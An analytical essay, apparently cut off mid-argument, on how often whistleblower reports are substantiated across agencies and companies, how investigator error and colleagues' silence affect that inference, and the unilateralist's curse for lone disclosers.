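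If better contact explained most of the gap, the share of anonymous reports confirmed should rise when more anonymous senders return to the system to answer questions. The median share of senders who returned rose by five percentage points in 2025, but NAVEX noted only a slight increase in the share of anonymous reports confirmed. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since a sender can return without adding anything useful.

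Comparing how reports arrive complicates the picture further. All the figures below are medians for 2025.

| Route | Confirmed | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 39% | 71% |
| Telephone hotline | 33% | 50% |
| Other, mostly in person | 60% | 3% |

Web reports were much more likely than hotline calls to be anonymous, yet investigators confirmed them more often. So anonymity can't be the only thing that affects how often reports are confirmed. People who write may take more time to set out dates and details, or they and callers may report different things.

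The 60% rate for other routes may not be strong evidence for talking to someone face to face, because complaints made in person are recorded differently. A hotline call creates a record whether or not the claim has merit, while a manager who hears a complaint in his office decides whether to log it. If he logs only the complaints that already seem sound, the rate will be high even if in-person disclosers are no more accurate than callers.

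### Nuclear safety allegations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees nuclear power stations and other civilian users of radioactive material, such as hospitals and fuel plants. It received 261 allegations in 2024, most of which contained one to three separate concerns. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, it substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about materials from 2020 to 2024. The 2024 rates were lower, at 18% and 39%, but some of that year's concerns were still open.

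The 22% rate for reactor concerns seems low for a technical industry, given that companies in the NAVEX data confirm about two-thirds of their safety reports. The rate would probably be higher without the two most common subjects, wrongdoing and discrimination, which depend on someone's state of mind rather than on equipment. The NRC defines wrongdoing as breaking its rules deliberately or through careless disregard, and discrimination as retaliation against people who raise safety concerns. By the end of April 2025, it had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

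Many materials concerns are easier to check. In recent years a large share have been about products such as smoke detectors and self-luminous gunsights, which contain small amounts of radioactive material and are often sold online. Distributors need an NRC licence, so staff can check the seller's name against the agency's records.

These figures include concerns from sources other than whistleblowers. Companies acting in their official capacity raised 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, often to tell the NRC about an internal investigation of their own staff, and the NRC's inspectors can also enter concerns. Companies and inspectors have usually seen some evidence already, so including them may make the confirmation rate for wrongdoing concerns higher than it would be for individual workers.

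As with the IRS, the rate depends on what is counted. The five-year averages count concerns, but the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (2026) counts an allegation as substantiated if at least one concern in it was right. For example, the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 21 allegations in 2024 about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, and its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* (2026) lists seven that the agency both substantiated and acted on. That is a third (calculated), compared with 18% of reactor concerns nationwide. Saint Lucie had unusual problems that year, so the counting method explains only part of the gap.

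The NRC seems to act on almost every reactor allegation it confirms. At all 27 sites from Arkansas Nuclear One to Quad Cities in its alphabetical lists, the number of substantiated allegations since 2022 equals the number that led to a regulatory response.

Suspected wrongdoing goes to a separate team of criminal investigators. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* states that they closed 62 investigations and reached a conclusion in every one, but doesn't give the number of allegations they substantiated. A finding can depend heavily on intent. In one of the report's examples, someone alleged that trainee reactor operators had deliberately falsified their training records by signing off on watches they hadn't completed. The case counts as unsubstantiated, although the investigators discovered a real training problem at the plant, where staff widely misunderstood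 the rules.

Another case involved a crew using a radioactive source to take industrial X-ray-style images. Investigators rejected claims of wrongdoing over warning signs and security barriers, but found that one worker had deliberately left the device unwatched in an area open to others. The case is one success if the agency counts whole allegations, but one success and several failures if it counts each concern within them.

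### Disclosures by federal employees

The US Office of Special Counsel (OSC) screens federal employees' disclosures of wrongdoing before anyone investigates them. If its lawyers think there is a substantial likelihood that a disclosure is right, they refer it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back. They can also pass a disclosure informally to the agency's lawyers or its inspector general (an internal watchdog), or close it.

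The counts below come from the OSC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The totals and percentages are calculated from them.

| Fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disclosures | 928 | 1,237 | 1,757 | 2,535 | 6,457 |
| Referred to agency heads | 27 | 19 | 28 | 23 | 97 |
| Substantiated, at least in part | 45 | 44 | 34 | 30 | 153 |
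| Unsubstantiated | 29 | 26 | 8 | 17 | 80 |
| Substantiated share of findings | 61% | 63% | 81% | 64% | 66% |

Agencies confirmed two-thirds of the disclosures on which they reached a finding, even though each confirmation meant admitting that something had gone wrong under their own management. OSC reviews whether an agency's report is reasonable, then sends it to the President and Congress with any comments from the whistleblower, and publishes it. If an agency dismisses a sound claim, the whistleblower, who is best placed to object, can do so in those comments.

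But OSC referred only 1.5% of new disclosures over the four years, so the 66% applies to a small group of disclosures that its lawyers had picked as strong. The screening may also have become stricter, since referrals fell from 2.9% of new disclosures in fiscal 2022 to 0.9% in 2025, as the number of disclosures almost tripled. Dividing the 30 substantiated disclosures of 2025 by the 2,535 new ones gives 1.2%, but like the SEC's award rate, this figure mixes cases from different years and counts every disclosure without a formal finding as a failure.

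The successful cases that OSC chose to describe involve facts an investigator could check. Employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration disclosed that the agency had listed working mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which allowed it to skip inspections required by law. At an agricultural research centre in Maryland, staff reported broken lifts, buildings without running water and fire suppression systems that didn't work.

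### Two very different rates for aviation safety

Airline and aircraft workers can report safety violations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Seattle Times analysed 728 such complaints from 2020 to 2023 and found that the FAA confirmed a violation in about 8.5% of them, according to Walsh in *Flying* magazine. AVweb's article *FAA Needs To Heed Whistleblowers* reports a higher rate in older OSC figures on the FAA's own employees, who had made 89 disclosures about aviation safety since 2007. OSC referred 44 of these to the Department of Transportation, which substantiated 39 of the 44 (89%).

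Screening accounts for much of the difference. OSC had set aside about half of the employees' disclosures before the Department of Transportation looked at the rest. Dividing the 39 confirmed disclosures by all 89 lowers the rate to 44% (calculated). The FAA's audit office also screens complaints, and the FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2021) describes a similar test of whether a violation is substantially likely. But the 8.5% rate includes complaints that failed the screening. The Seattle Times found that the office had dismissed nearly 40% of complaints before the fact-finding stage. Excluding those raises the rate to about 14% (calculated).

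That still leaves a large gap between 14% and 89%. FAA employees may understand the rules better than baggage handlers or factory workers do. The FAA's test is also narrower than OSC's. The FAA looks for a violation of an order, regulation or law on aviation safety, while OSC also accepts disclosures of gross mismanagement and of substantial danger to the public. If a mechanic accurately reported a dangerous practice that broke no rule, the FAA would count the report as unsubstantiated.

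Who investigates could also matter. The audit office passes complaints to other parts of the FAA, which investigate and report back to it. If those offices oversee the airline or manufacturer in question, confirming a complaint may mean admitting that their own inspectors missed something. The FAA disputes parts of the newspaper's analysis. It says it investigates more complaints than the paper claimed and that its audit office is more independent.

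The FAA dismisses some complaints because they give too little information or repeat an existing allegation, so the dismissed complaints can't all be treated as false. Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA's Overwhelmed System for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* quotes the Seattle Times as saying it is "impossible to know" how many of the dismissed complaints have no merit.

If every finding was correct, between 8.5% and about 48% of the complaints to the FAA were true. The low figure assumes that none of the dismissed complaints were true, and the high figure assumes that all of them were. On the same assumptions about the disclosures OSC set aside, the range for the FAA employees is 44% to 94%. The ranges overlap slightly, so the reported rates of 8.5% and 89% don't prove that one group was more accurate than the other. The employees probably were, because the two groups could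 have been equally accurate only if nearly every complaint the FAA dismissed was true and nearly every disclosure OSC set aside was false.

### Does a surge of reports mean that something is wrong?

NAVEX generally treats a high volume of internal reports as a good sign, because it suggests that employees trust the system. Its clients received a record median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. The NRC treats a high volume of allegations from workers at a nuclear plant as a possible warning, because it may mean they are afraid to raise problems with their managers. The two views are compatible, because workers who trust their employer will usually report internally, while those who don't may go straight to the regulator.

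The NRC uses a numerical rule to spot such plants. It takes the median number of allegations from workers and other on-site sources at operating reactor sites, which was 3 in 2024, and looks more closely at any site well above it. For a site with two reactors, the threshold is three times the median. Two sites crossed their thresholds in 2024. On-site allegations rose from 3 to 11 at Quad Cities in Illinois and from 4 to 20 at Saint Lucie.

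The warning proved right at one of the two plants. Inspectors spoke to 179 people at Quad Cities and concluded that workers felt able to raise concerns. At Saint Lucie, they interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had created a "chilled" environment, in which most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their managers. The NRC therefore substantiated the workers' allegations about the department, but none of the discrimination concerns from the plant that year.

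The result at Saint Lucie depended on whom the inspectors asked. Another team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and found that they felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. If the NRC had relied on those interviews alone, it could have recorded the operators' allegations as unsubstantiated.

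## Does an unsubstantiated claim mean that the discloser was wrong?

An unsubstantiated claim may be a lie, an honest mistake, a true claim that nobody could prove, or an accurate account of something that broke no rule. In surveys of European and US organisations, respondents judged between 2% and 12% of the reports they received to be malicious, too few to explain most unsubstantiated claims. The surveys don't count honest mistakes or true claims that went unproved, so any estimate of those depends on an assumption about how often investigators get it wrong.

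### Four kinds of unsubstantiated claim

Suppose investigators fail to confirm the hospital clerk's report that her employer bills for operations it never performed. She may have invented the story to get back at her supervisor. She may have misread a billing code and mistaken invoices for blood tests for invoices for surgery. The hospital may have done what she reported and destroyed the records. Or it may have charged an outrageous but legal price for operations that did take place.

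Most statistics would record the same result in all four cases, although the clerk was dishonest in only one and described events accurately in two. Real cases can also fall between the categories. For example, the NRC rejected the claim that training records were falsified but found a training problem.

Bank supervisors, for example, publish little about these differences. According to the European Central Bank's *Annual Report on whistleblowing activities in the SSM in 2025*, the ECB and national supervisors received 592 reports in 2025 that appeared to concern the rules on how banks manage their risks. Some lacked the quality or evidence to justify any action, and a full assessment might find that others fall outside the supervisors' remit. Supervisors judged that 55% of the reports came from people without access to a bank's internal information, who would struggle to supply proof even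 if they were right.

The ECB says that 82% of follow-up measures were investigations, 16% were supervisory measures and 2% were enforcement or sanctioning proceedings. These are shares of the measures taken, so we can't use them to work out what happened to the 592 reports. The ECB doesn't say how many reports it confirmed or how many failed for lack of evidence.

### How many reports are malicious?

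Most of the survey data come from the University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons in Switzerland, which publishes its company surveys with EQS Group, a seller of whistleblowing software. For *Whistleblowing Report 2021*, Hauser, Bretti-Rainalter and Blumer (2021) surveyed 1,239 companies with 20 or more employees in Germany, France, the UK and Switzerland. Those with a reporting office classified the reports they received in 2020 as relevant, not relevant or abusive.

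*Whistleblowing-Meldestellen in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Hauser, Bretti Rainalter and Stampfli, 2023) reports responses from the Swiss federal audit office, all 26 cantons and seven large cities. Nineteen of these 34 public bodies had a reporting office. The latest company survey covered 2,200 companies in seven countries, including the United States. Its overall results come from EQS Group's *4 in 10 companies exposed to misconduct in their organization* (2025), and its German results come from *Whistleblowing Report 2025* (2025), an article in the German trade magazine Compliance. An empty cell means the source gives no figure.

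| Organisations | Abusive | Not relevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss companies, 2020 | 5.7% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| French companies, 2020 | 6.4% | 29.6% | 64.0% |
| UK companies, 2020 | 8.2% | 41.3% | 50.5% |
| German companies, 2020 | 10.7% | 45.1% | 44.2% |
| Swiss public bodies, 2022 | 2% | | about 60% |
| Companies in seven countries, 2025 survey | 10% | | 61% |
| German companies, 2025 survey | 12% | | 57% |

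An "abusive" report can be true. The 2021 report uses the word for reports meant to harm the company or its employees, and for purely opportunistic ones. The 2025 survey defines it as intending to damage the reputation of a company or person. If an employee truthfully reports her boss for theft because she hates him, her report could count as abusive under either definition. A false report made to get a colleague's job, with no particular wish to harm anyone's reputation, might not count under the 2025 definition.

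Summaries of the surveys tend not to make this distinction. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Whistleblowing* (2024) describes the 2% as reports that "turned out to be malicious". EQS Group concludes that allowing anonymity does not lead to more "false or malicious" reports, although the survey asked about motive.

The organisations also had to guess at senders' motives, often without knowing who they were. Among companies that accepted anonymous reports in 2020, 48% of first reports were unsigned, and the companies later learned the sender's identity in just under a fifth of those. A company might be tempted to call an embarrassing report abusive, and it might mistake a skilful lie for a report made in good faith.

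The percentages in the 2021 report also come from only about a third of its 1,239 companies, because just over 60% had a reporting office and only about half of those offices received any reports in 2020. For the Swiss public bodies, 2% of 621 reports is about 12 (calculated). The apparent rise from 2020 to 2025 is hard to interpret because the definition changed, the survey added countries, and the newer figures include complaints from customers and suppliers.

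In the 2021 report, a relevant report is one that concerns a compliance matter, such as bribery or discrimination, so the "relevant" column is not a substantiation rate. A clerk who honestly but wrongly suspected bribery would have sent a relevant report. The reports classed as not relevant had no abusive intent but went to the wrong office, for example because they concerned a technical fault or a manager's leadership style. Many of those may have been accurate accounts of things that broke no rule, though some were probably mistaken.

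Even with these weaknesses, the surveys make it unlikely that lying explains most unsubstantiated claims. NAVEX's median company leaves 56% of decided reports unsubstantiated. If 10% of reports were deliberate lies and investigators substantiated none of them, lies would account for 10 of every 56 unsubstantiated reports, or 18%. This calculation is rough because it combines surveys of different companies. But 28% of reports would have to be lies, nearly three times as many, to explain half of the unsubstantiated ones.

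Both the 2021 and 2025 surveys found that companies that allow anonymous reports do not receive a higher share of abusive ones. About half of first reports at such companies in 2020 were anonymous, so we would expect a higher share if anonymous reporters were much more likely to be malicious. This is some evidence that companies confirm fewer anonymous reports than named ones for other reasons, such as the difficulty of asking the sender questions.

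### Correcting for investigators' mistakes

If we knew how often investigators made mistakes, we could work back from the substantiation rate to the share of claims that were true. Let *p* be the share of claims that are true, *s* the chance that investigators substantiate a true claim, and *f* the chance that they substantiate a false one. True claims contribute *ps* to the observed rate *r*, and false claims contribute (1 − *p*)*f*. So

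*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and therefore

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the substantiation rate is 44%, NAVEX's median, and investigators confirm 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones, then *p*, the share of claims that are true, is 0.39 divided by 0.65, or 60%. Out of 1,000 claims, 600 would be true. Investigators would confirm 420 of those and 20 of the 400 false ones, which makes 440 in total, or 44%.

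The table applies the formula to the same 44% rate under four sets of assumptions. All the values of *s* and *f* are invented.

| Chance of confirming a true claim (*s*) | Chance of confirming a false claim (*f*) | Share of all claims that are true (*p*) | Share of unsubstantiated claims that are true | Share of substantiated claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 39% | 7% | 21% |
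| 90% | 5% | 46% | 8% | 6% |
| 70% | 5% | 60% | 32% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 87% | 77% | 2% |

The same published substantiation rate is compatible with investigators confirming 90% of true claims or only half of them. In the first case, a discloser whose claim goes unsubstantiated was very probably wrong, but in the second she was probably right.

The share of true reports that investigators confirm (*s*) is probably lower for subjects that depend on motive, such as retaliation. NAVEX's clients confirmed 16% of retaliation reports in 2025. If they confirmed 70% of true reports and 5% of false ones (*f*), 17% of the reports would have been true. If they confirmed only 30% of true reports, with *f* unchanged, 44% would have been true.

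The formula treats each claim as either true or false, so an accurate report of something legal counts as false, and a report that is right about one allegation in five has to be counted as entirely true or entirely false. It also works only if *r* lies between *f* and *s*. If investigators confirm 44% of all claims, they can't be confirming only 40% of true ones and 5% of false ones. The 44% is a median across thousands of companies whose investigators differ in skill, so the resulting *p* is an illustration rather than an estimate for any one company.

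Researchers could estimate *s* by collecting claims that a confession or newly discovered documents later proved right, and checking what share the original investigators had confirmed. They could estimate *f* the same way from claims that later evidence disproved. Both samples would be unrepresentative, because the truth comes out more often in large or badly hidden cases.

A second team could also re-examine a random sample of closed files without knowing the first team's findings. Disagreement would show that at least one team was wrong, but agreement would be less informative because both could miss a fraud if the file lacked the crucial document. To test investigations of physical hazards, a company could plant a fault, have someone report it, and see whether the investigators found it.

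### What undecided cases do to the estimate

The formula covers only claims that investigators decided. In the earlier example of an agency with 1,000 reports, investigators substantiated 130 of the 400 they looked into and could not decide another 100. If all their findings were right, between 130 (32.5%) and 230 (57.5%) of the 400 claims were true.

Mistakes by investigators widen this range. They substantiated 43.3% of the 300 claims they decided. If they confirm 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones, about 177 of those 300 claims were true, and the range for all 400 becomes 44% to 69%. If they confirm 90% of true claims and 15% of false ones, about 113 were true, and the range is 28% to 53%. So without better evidence about the investigators' accuracy, the share of the 400 claims that were true could be from 28% to 69%. This excludes the 600 reports that nobody investigated.

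### What later happened to the accused companies

Another test of disclosers' claims is what happens to the companies they accuse. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, studied companies whose employees had alleged financial misdeeds. Share prices fell an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around the announcement of an allegation. The fall was 7.3% for allegations of earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better.

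Investors evidently took the claims seriously, but they may have been worried about legal costs and bad publicity as much as about fraud. Better evidence is that the accused companies were later more likely than similar companies to restate their accounts and to face lawsuits from shareholders.

This suggests that the allegations contained real information on average, but it doesn't show what share of them were true. Suppose 20 of 100 accused companies later restate their accounts, compared with 10 of 100 similar companies. The extra 10 suggest that some disclosers had noticed a real problem. But each of the other 80 might have done nothing wrong, hidden its wrongdoing successfully, or quietly corrected its books before anyone required a restatement. An allegation can also cause a restatement by leading auditors to look harder and find an error that the discloser knew nothing about.

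Researchers would have to follow dismissed claims separately to learn about them. Some of the data exist, because OSHA must pass the allegations in Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to the SEC. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* uses a set of these complaints, which researchers obtained through a freedom of information request. However, it leaves out allegations with no corresponding enforcement action, which are the ones we most want to know about.

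A researcher could check how many of the employers in the 466 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that OSHA dismissed from fiscal 2018 to 2023 later restated their accounts or faced an SEC case, and compare that rate with the rates for similar companies and for employers that settled. If the rate was no higher than for similar companies, that would be a reason to think most of the underlying fraud allegations were wrong. If it was as high as for employers that settled, a dismissal would be very weak evidence about whether there had been fraud. The second result wouldn't be surprising, since OSHA rules only on the retaliation.

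### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, worked out that the returns Bernard Madoff reported to his investors could not be real. He sent the SEC versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last one listed about 30 warning signs, including that Madoff claimed to trade more options than the market could supply. Markopolos considered it unlikely that Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, and "highly likely" that he was running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid old investors with new investors' money.

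According to a 2009 report by the SEC's inspector general, the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff from 1992 to 2008 and carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff never verified his trades with an independent third party. The staff who handled the 2005 complaint were sceptical of Markopolos partly because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. They also accepted Madoff's explanations when he gave evasive or contradictory answers.

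In 2007 SEC staff recommended closing the case and wrote that they had found no evidence of fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when investors were withdrawing money that he didn't have. Until then, anyone counting outcomes would have classed Markopolos's claims as unsubstantiated, and each new submission to the SEC would have counted as another failure even though his arguments were getting stronger.

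The Markopolos case doesn't tell us how often the SEC overlooks a true claim. It is famous because the SEC's failure was so extreme, and we know about it only because the scheme collapsed. For each person who was right, as Markopolos was, many others may have sent the SEC equally confident analyses that accused honest funds of fraud.

A finding of "no evidence" is strong evidence against a claim if investigators made the check that would have exposed the wrongdoing. In Madoff's case, that check was a request to the clearing house that held his firm's securities. Without such a check, the finding is weak evidence, no matter how many investigations the agency opened.

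### Claims that investigators wrongly upheld

Investigators can also confirm false claims. In the table above, if they confirm 90% of true claims and 15% of false ones, 21% of the substantiated claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims, they would confirm 92 false ones and miss 39 true ones. If they instead confirm 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones, they would confirm 20 false claims and miss 180 true ones.

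The number of findings later overturned is a poor guide to the size of this error. In 2014 a Texas jury upheld a whistleblower's claim that Trinity Industries had changed the design of a highway guardrail part without telling the government. An appeals court threw out the $663 million judgment in 2017, even though Trinity had changed the design as the whistleblower said. It did so largely because the government had kept paying for the part after learning of the changes, so the omission did not meet the legal requirement of being material to the government's decision to pay.

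Many wrongly confirmed claims are probably never exposed. A wrongly dismissed claim may be proved right when a fraud collapses or a machine fails, but if a company wrongly concludes that a manager harassed somebody, no later event is likely to reveal the mistake. The manager may be able to sue, or may leave. He also has less protection in a company investigation than in court, where he could question the witnesses against him.

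Companies can have their own reasons to uphold a weak claim, for example if they already wanted the accused manager to go or if upholding it costs less than a dispute with the person who complained. When the accused is a senior executive, they usually have an incentive to reject the claim instead. Companies are therefore likely to wrongly uphold complaints more often when they concern junior staff, and to wrongly reject them more often when they concern senior executives.

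## What do the rates say about a person who discloses alone?

Published substantiation rates are a poor guide to how often lone disclosers are right, because they combine people whose colleagues stay silent with people whose colleagues make the same claim. In the invented example below, 62.5% of all reports are true, but only 0.3% are true when just one of the 20 people who saw the evidence reports it.

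### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to be wary of people who act alone. Suppose several people could each publish a secret, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit the public. They have to estimate the benefit, and some will estimate it too high. If publishing would be harmful, most of them will probably hold back, but one person publishing is enough to reveal the secret. That person is likely to be the one who overestimated the benefit most. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overvalued the item.

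In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus an independent random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V* is negative, one person wrongly thinks the action worthwhile with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, then each person's chance of acting, *p*, is about 16%. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20 (calculated).

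Everyone in this model is honest and wants to do good, so good motives don't protect a discloser from the curse. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) judged that at least 26 of 30 well-known whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. That is a better reason to think they weren't lying than to think they had read the evidence correctly.

The curse is a bigger problem for leaks than for confidential reports. A regulator can check a mistaken report and close the file, but a company may never recover from a false story in a newspaper. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is worse when an action is irreversible, though people still waste resources undoing reversible mistakes.

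### Twenty people see the same evidence

A substantiation rate measures how often reports are upheld, not how often people who see the evidence judge it correctly. Suppose 20 accountants see an odd payment. Nineteen correctly recognise it as a refund, and one reports it as a bribe. The company's statistics will include the one unsubstantiated report but not the 19 correct judgements.

Suppose 1,000 workplaces have records that look suspicious, and 10% of those workplaces have real wrongdoing. Each insider who sees the records has a 30% chance of speaking up if there is wrongdoing and a 2% chance if there isn't.

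If each workplace has only one such insider, 30 people will report real wrongdoing and 18 will raise a false alarm. A sole witness who speaks is therefore right 62.5% of the time (30 out of 48).

Now suppose that 20 insiders in each workplace see the same evidence and decide independently whether to speak.

| Insiders who speak | Workplaces with wrongdoing | Workplaces without | Chance that the claim is true |
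|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 601 | No claim |
| Exactly one | 0.7 | 245 | 0.3% |
| At least two | 99.2 | 54 | 65% |
| At least one | 99.9 | 299 | 25% |

If 20 people might each make a mistake, at least one of them raises a false alarm in a third of the workplaces with no wrongdoing. Where the wrongdoing is real, we would expect about six people to speak up, so it would be very strange to hear from only one.

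Investigators who never made mistakes could still publish very different substantiation rates for these workplaces, depending on what they counted. They would receive 600 true reports and 360 false ones, which is a rate of 62.5%. If they counted workplaces instead of reports, the rate would be 25%. Neither rate would apply to a discloser whose 19 colleagues had said nothing.

### What colleagues' silence shows

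The 0.3% figure is based on a 30% chance that a person who sees real wrongdoing will report it. If fear cuts that chance to 5%, a person who discloses alone in a group of 20 is right 13% of the time. Her colleagues' silence is then weaker evidence against her, because they would probably have stayed silent even if the wrongdoing were real.

This calculation assumes that fear silences only people who have seen real wrongdoing, which could happen if guilty employers are more threatening than innocent ones. But frightened employees may also keep mistaken suspicions to themselves. If fear cuts the chance of a false alarm in the same proportion, from 2% to 0.33%, a person who discloses alone is right 40% of the time.

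The table gives the chance that a claim is true when exactly one person speaks. The percentages in brackets are the chances that an insider speaks when the wrongdoing is real and when it isn't.

| Insiders who saw the evidence | Free to speak (30%, 2%) | Fear silences true claims (5%, 2%) | Fear silences true and false claims (5%, 0.33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 22% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 58% |
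| 10 | 7% | 17% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 13% | 40% |

Whether being alone counts against a discloser therefore depends on who else saw the evidence and how free they were to speak. If she was the only person with access to the accounts, nobody else's silence counts against her. But if 20 colleagues had the same access and could easily have spoken, their silence is strong evidence that she is mistaken.

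Surveys suggest that many people keep quiet about things they believe are wrong. *Varsling i norsk arbeidsliv 2018*, a report by the Norwegian research institute Fafo, draws on a survey of 3,955 workers. About 16% had come across wrongdoing at work in the previous year, and only 52% of those had reported it. The main reason for silence was fear of the consequences, according to the English summary, *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*. In a 2008 Norwegian survey, described in a Fafo research review, 34% of those who stayed silent saw no point in reporting, 19% didn't want to cause trouble, and 31% thought the matter wasn't serious enough. Only the last of these reasons casts doubt on a colleague's decision to report.

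These surveys probably understate how often silence reflects disagreement, because they measure silence only among people who believed they had seen wrongdoing. They leave out anyone who saw the same facts and thought them innocent, and the silence of those colleagues should worry a lone discloser most.

### When insiders make the same mistake

The example also assumes that insiders' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that in 5% of innocent workplaces, a misleading spreadsheet makes the records look exactly like fraud, so each insider there has a 30% chance of speaking. In the other innocent workplaces, each insider's chance is 0.53%, which keeps the average chance of a false alarm at 2%.

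| Insiders who speak, out of 20 | True if mistakes are independent | True if some mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| At least one | 25% | 43% |
| At least five | Over 99.9% | 69% |

Shared mistakes weaken the curse because they concentrate false alarms in fewer workplaces. They also make agreement much less convincing. However many people speak, the chance that they are right never rises above 69%, because they may all have relied on the same faulty spreadsheet.

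Colleagues can also share a reason for staying silent. If a company lawyer assured all 19 that the payments were legal, their silence reflects the lawyer's opinion more than 19 separate judgements.

### Should a lone discloser defer to her colleagues?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become more reluctant to do so, by enough to cancel out the curse. They can demand stronger evidence when more people could act. In a version of the model where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the only person able to act should do so if her estimate of the value is above zero. If two people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four are, above 1. They can also hold a majority vote, or imagine one, among everyone able to act.

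Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing is a hard case for this principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them.

They reply that people may remember the lone actors who did good and forget those who did harm. They add that the imaginary vote could include members of the public, who might have supported Ellsberg. And even if lone action has done more good than harm, they argue, this may be because people were too deferential for other reasons, and the curse brought them closer to the right amount of dissent. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the historical record more weight and rejects the principle because of it.

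How researchers choose their cases gives the first reply some support. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers, and they warn that their sample includes only people who succeeded. Like the Madoff case, their sample can't show how many other whistleblowers were wrong.

But the last reply suggests that the principle often fits whistleblowing badly. Fear of retaliation already makes people reluctant to speak. It was a deterrent in at least 43% of Beri and Baker's cases, even though all of those cases involved people who went on to disclose. A vote among insiders could also include the people responsible for the wrongdoing. Deferring to colleagues makes more sense when the evidence is ambiguous and many disinterested colleagues have seen it and could object without risking their jobs.

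### Do lone disclosers succeed less often than groups?

A search found no programmes that publish separate outcomes for lone and joint disclosers. The SEC's awards show why such data would be hard to interpret. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon, the SEC treated two people who shared a $6 million award as a single whistleblower, partly because they had presented themselves as a team and used the same lawyer. Brasseur reports in *SEC’s latest whistleblower award worth note beyond $104M payout* that seven of the 11 people who sought a share of another award received one. Some of the 11 may have thought they were acting alone. A programme that classified people by how they filed would miss any support or agreement they didn't know about.

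Fafo reports that 83% of whistleblowers in the Norwegian survey from 2008 acted on their own, and that 51% of all whistleblowers said the wrongdoing stopped or lessened afterwards. If both figures cover the same people, a rough estimate is that between 41% and 61% of those who acted on their own reported this improvement (calculated). The low figure assumes that everyone else reported it too, and the high figure assumes that nobody else did.

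So reporting alone is normal in Norway and often seems to work. However, only 23% of those invited answered the survey, and the disclosers themselves judged the results of their reports. Many lone reporters may also have had colleagues who privately agreed with them, which would make them quite different from the lone voice among 20.

The closest large study compares first-hand and second-hand reports. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), a post by the researchers, covers over 2 million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies from 2004 to 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) appears to describe the same research but puts the difference at "nearly twice as likely".

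One possible reason for the higher rate is that a second-hand report involves at least two people, the person who told the discloser what happened and the discloser, who believed it enough to pass it on. But the researchers also found that managers assumed these disclosers had checked their information and wanted to help. The higher rate may therefore partly reflect managers' trust, so it isn't a direct test of whether a second witness makes a claim more likely to be true.

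Corroboration should matter most when there is little other evidence. In Fafo's 2018 survey, six in ten of the managers and employee representatives who receive reports said that cases are difficult because they often come down to one person's word against another's. In such cases, a document can help a lone discloser as much as a second witness would, without putting a colleague's job at risk.

Some companies could also wait for a second discloser. Radical Compliance's *A Thought on Whistleblower Programs* (2021) describes software that can hold an employee's harassment complaint until somebody else drafts one about the same person. In the example with 20 insiders who are free to speak, waiting for a second discloser would raise the share of true claims from 25% to 65% and miss less than 1% of the real wrongdoing. If fear has cut each insider's chance of speaking from 30% to 5%, the same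 rule would miss 74% of the real wrongdoing, compared with 36% if one discloser were enough. The software might reduce that fear by promising employees that they won't be alone in complaining, but if it doesn't, the rule is dangerous.

### How sure should she be?

A lone discloser doesn't need to be certain, or even more likely right than wrong, if a true report would do much more good than a false one would do harm. Let *p* be the chance that her claim is true, *B* the benefit of a true disclosure and *C* the cost of a false one. The expected benefit is greater than the expected cost if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

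*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

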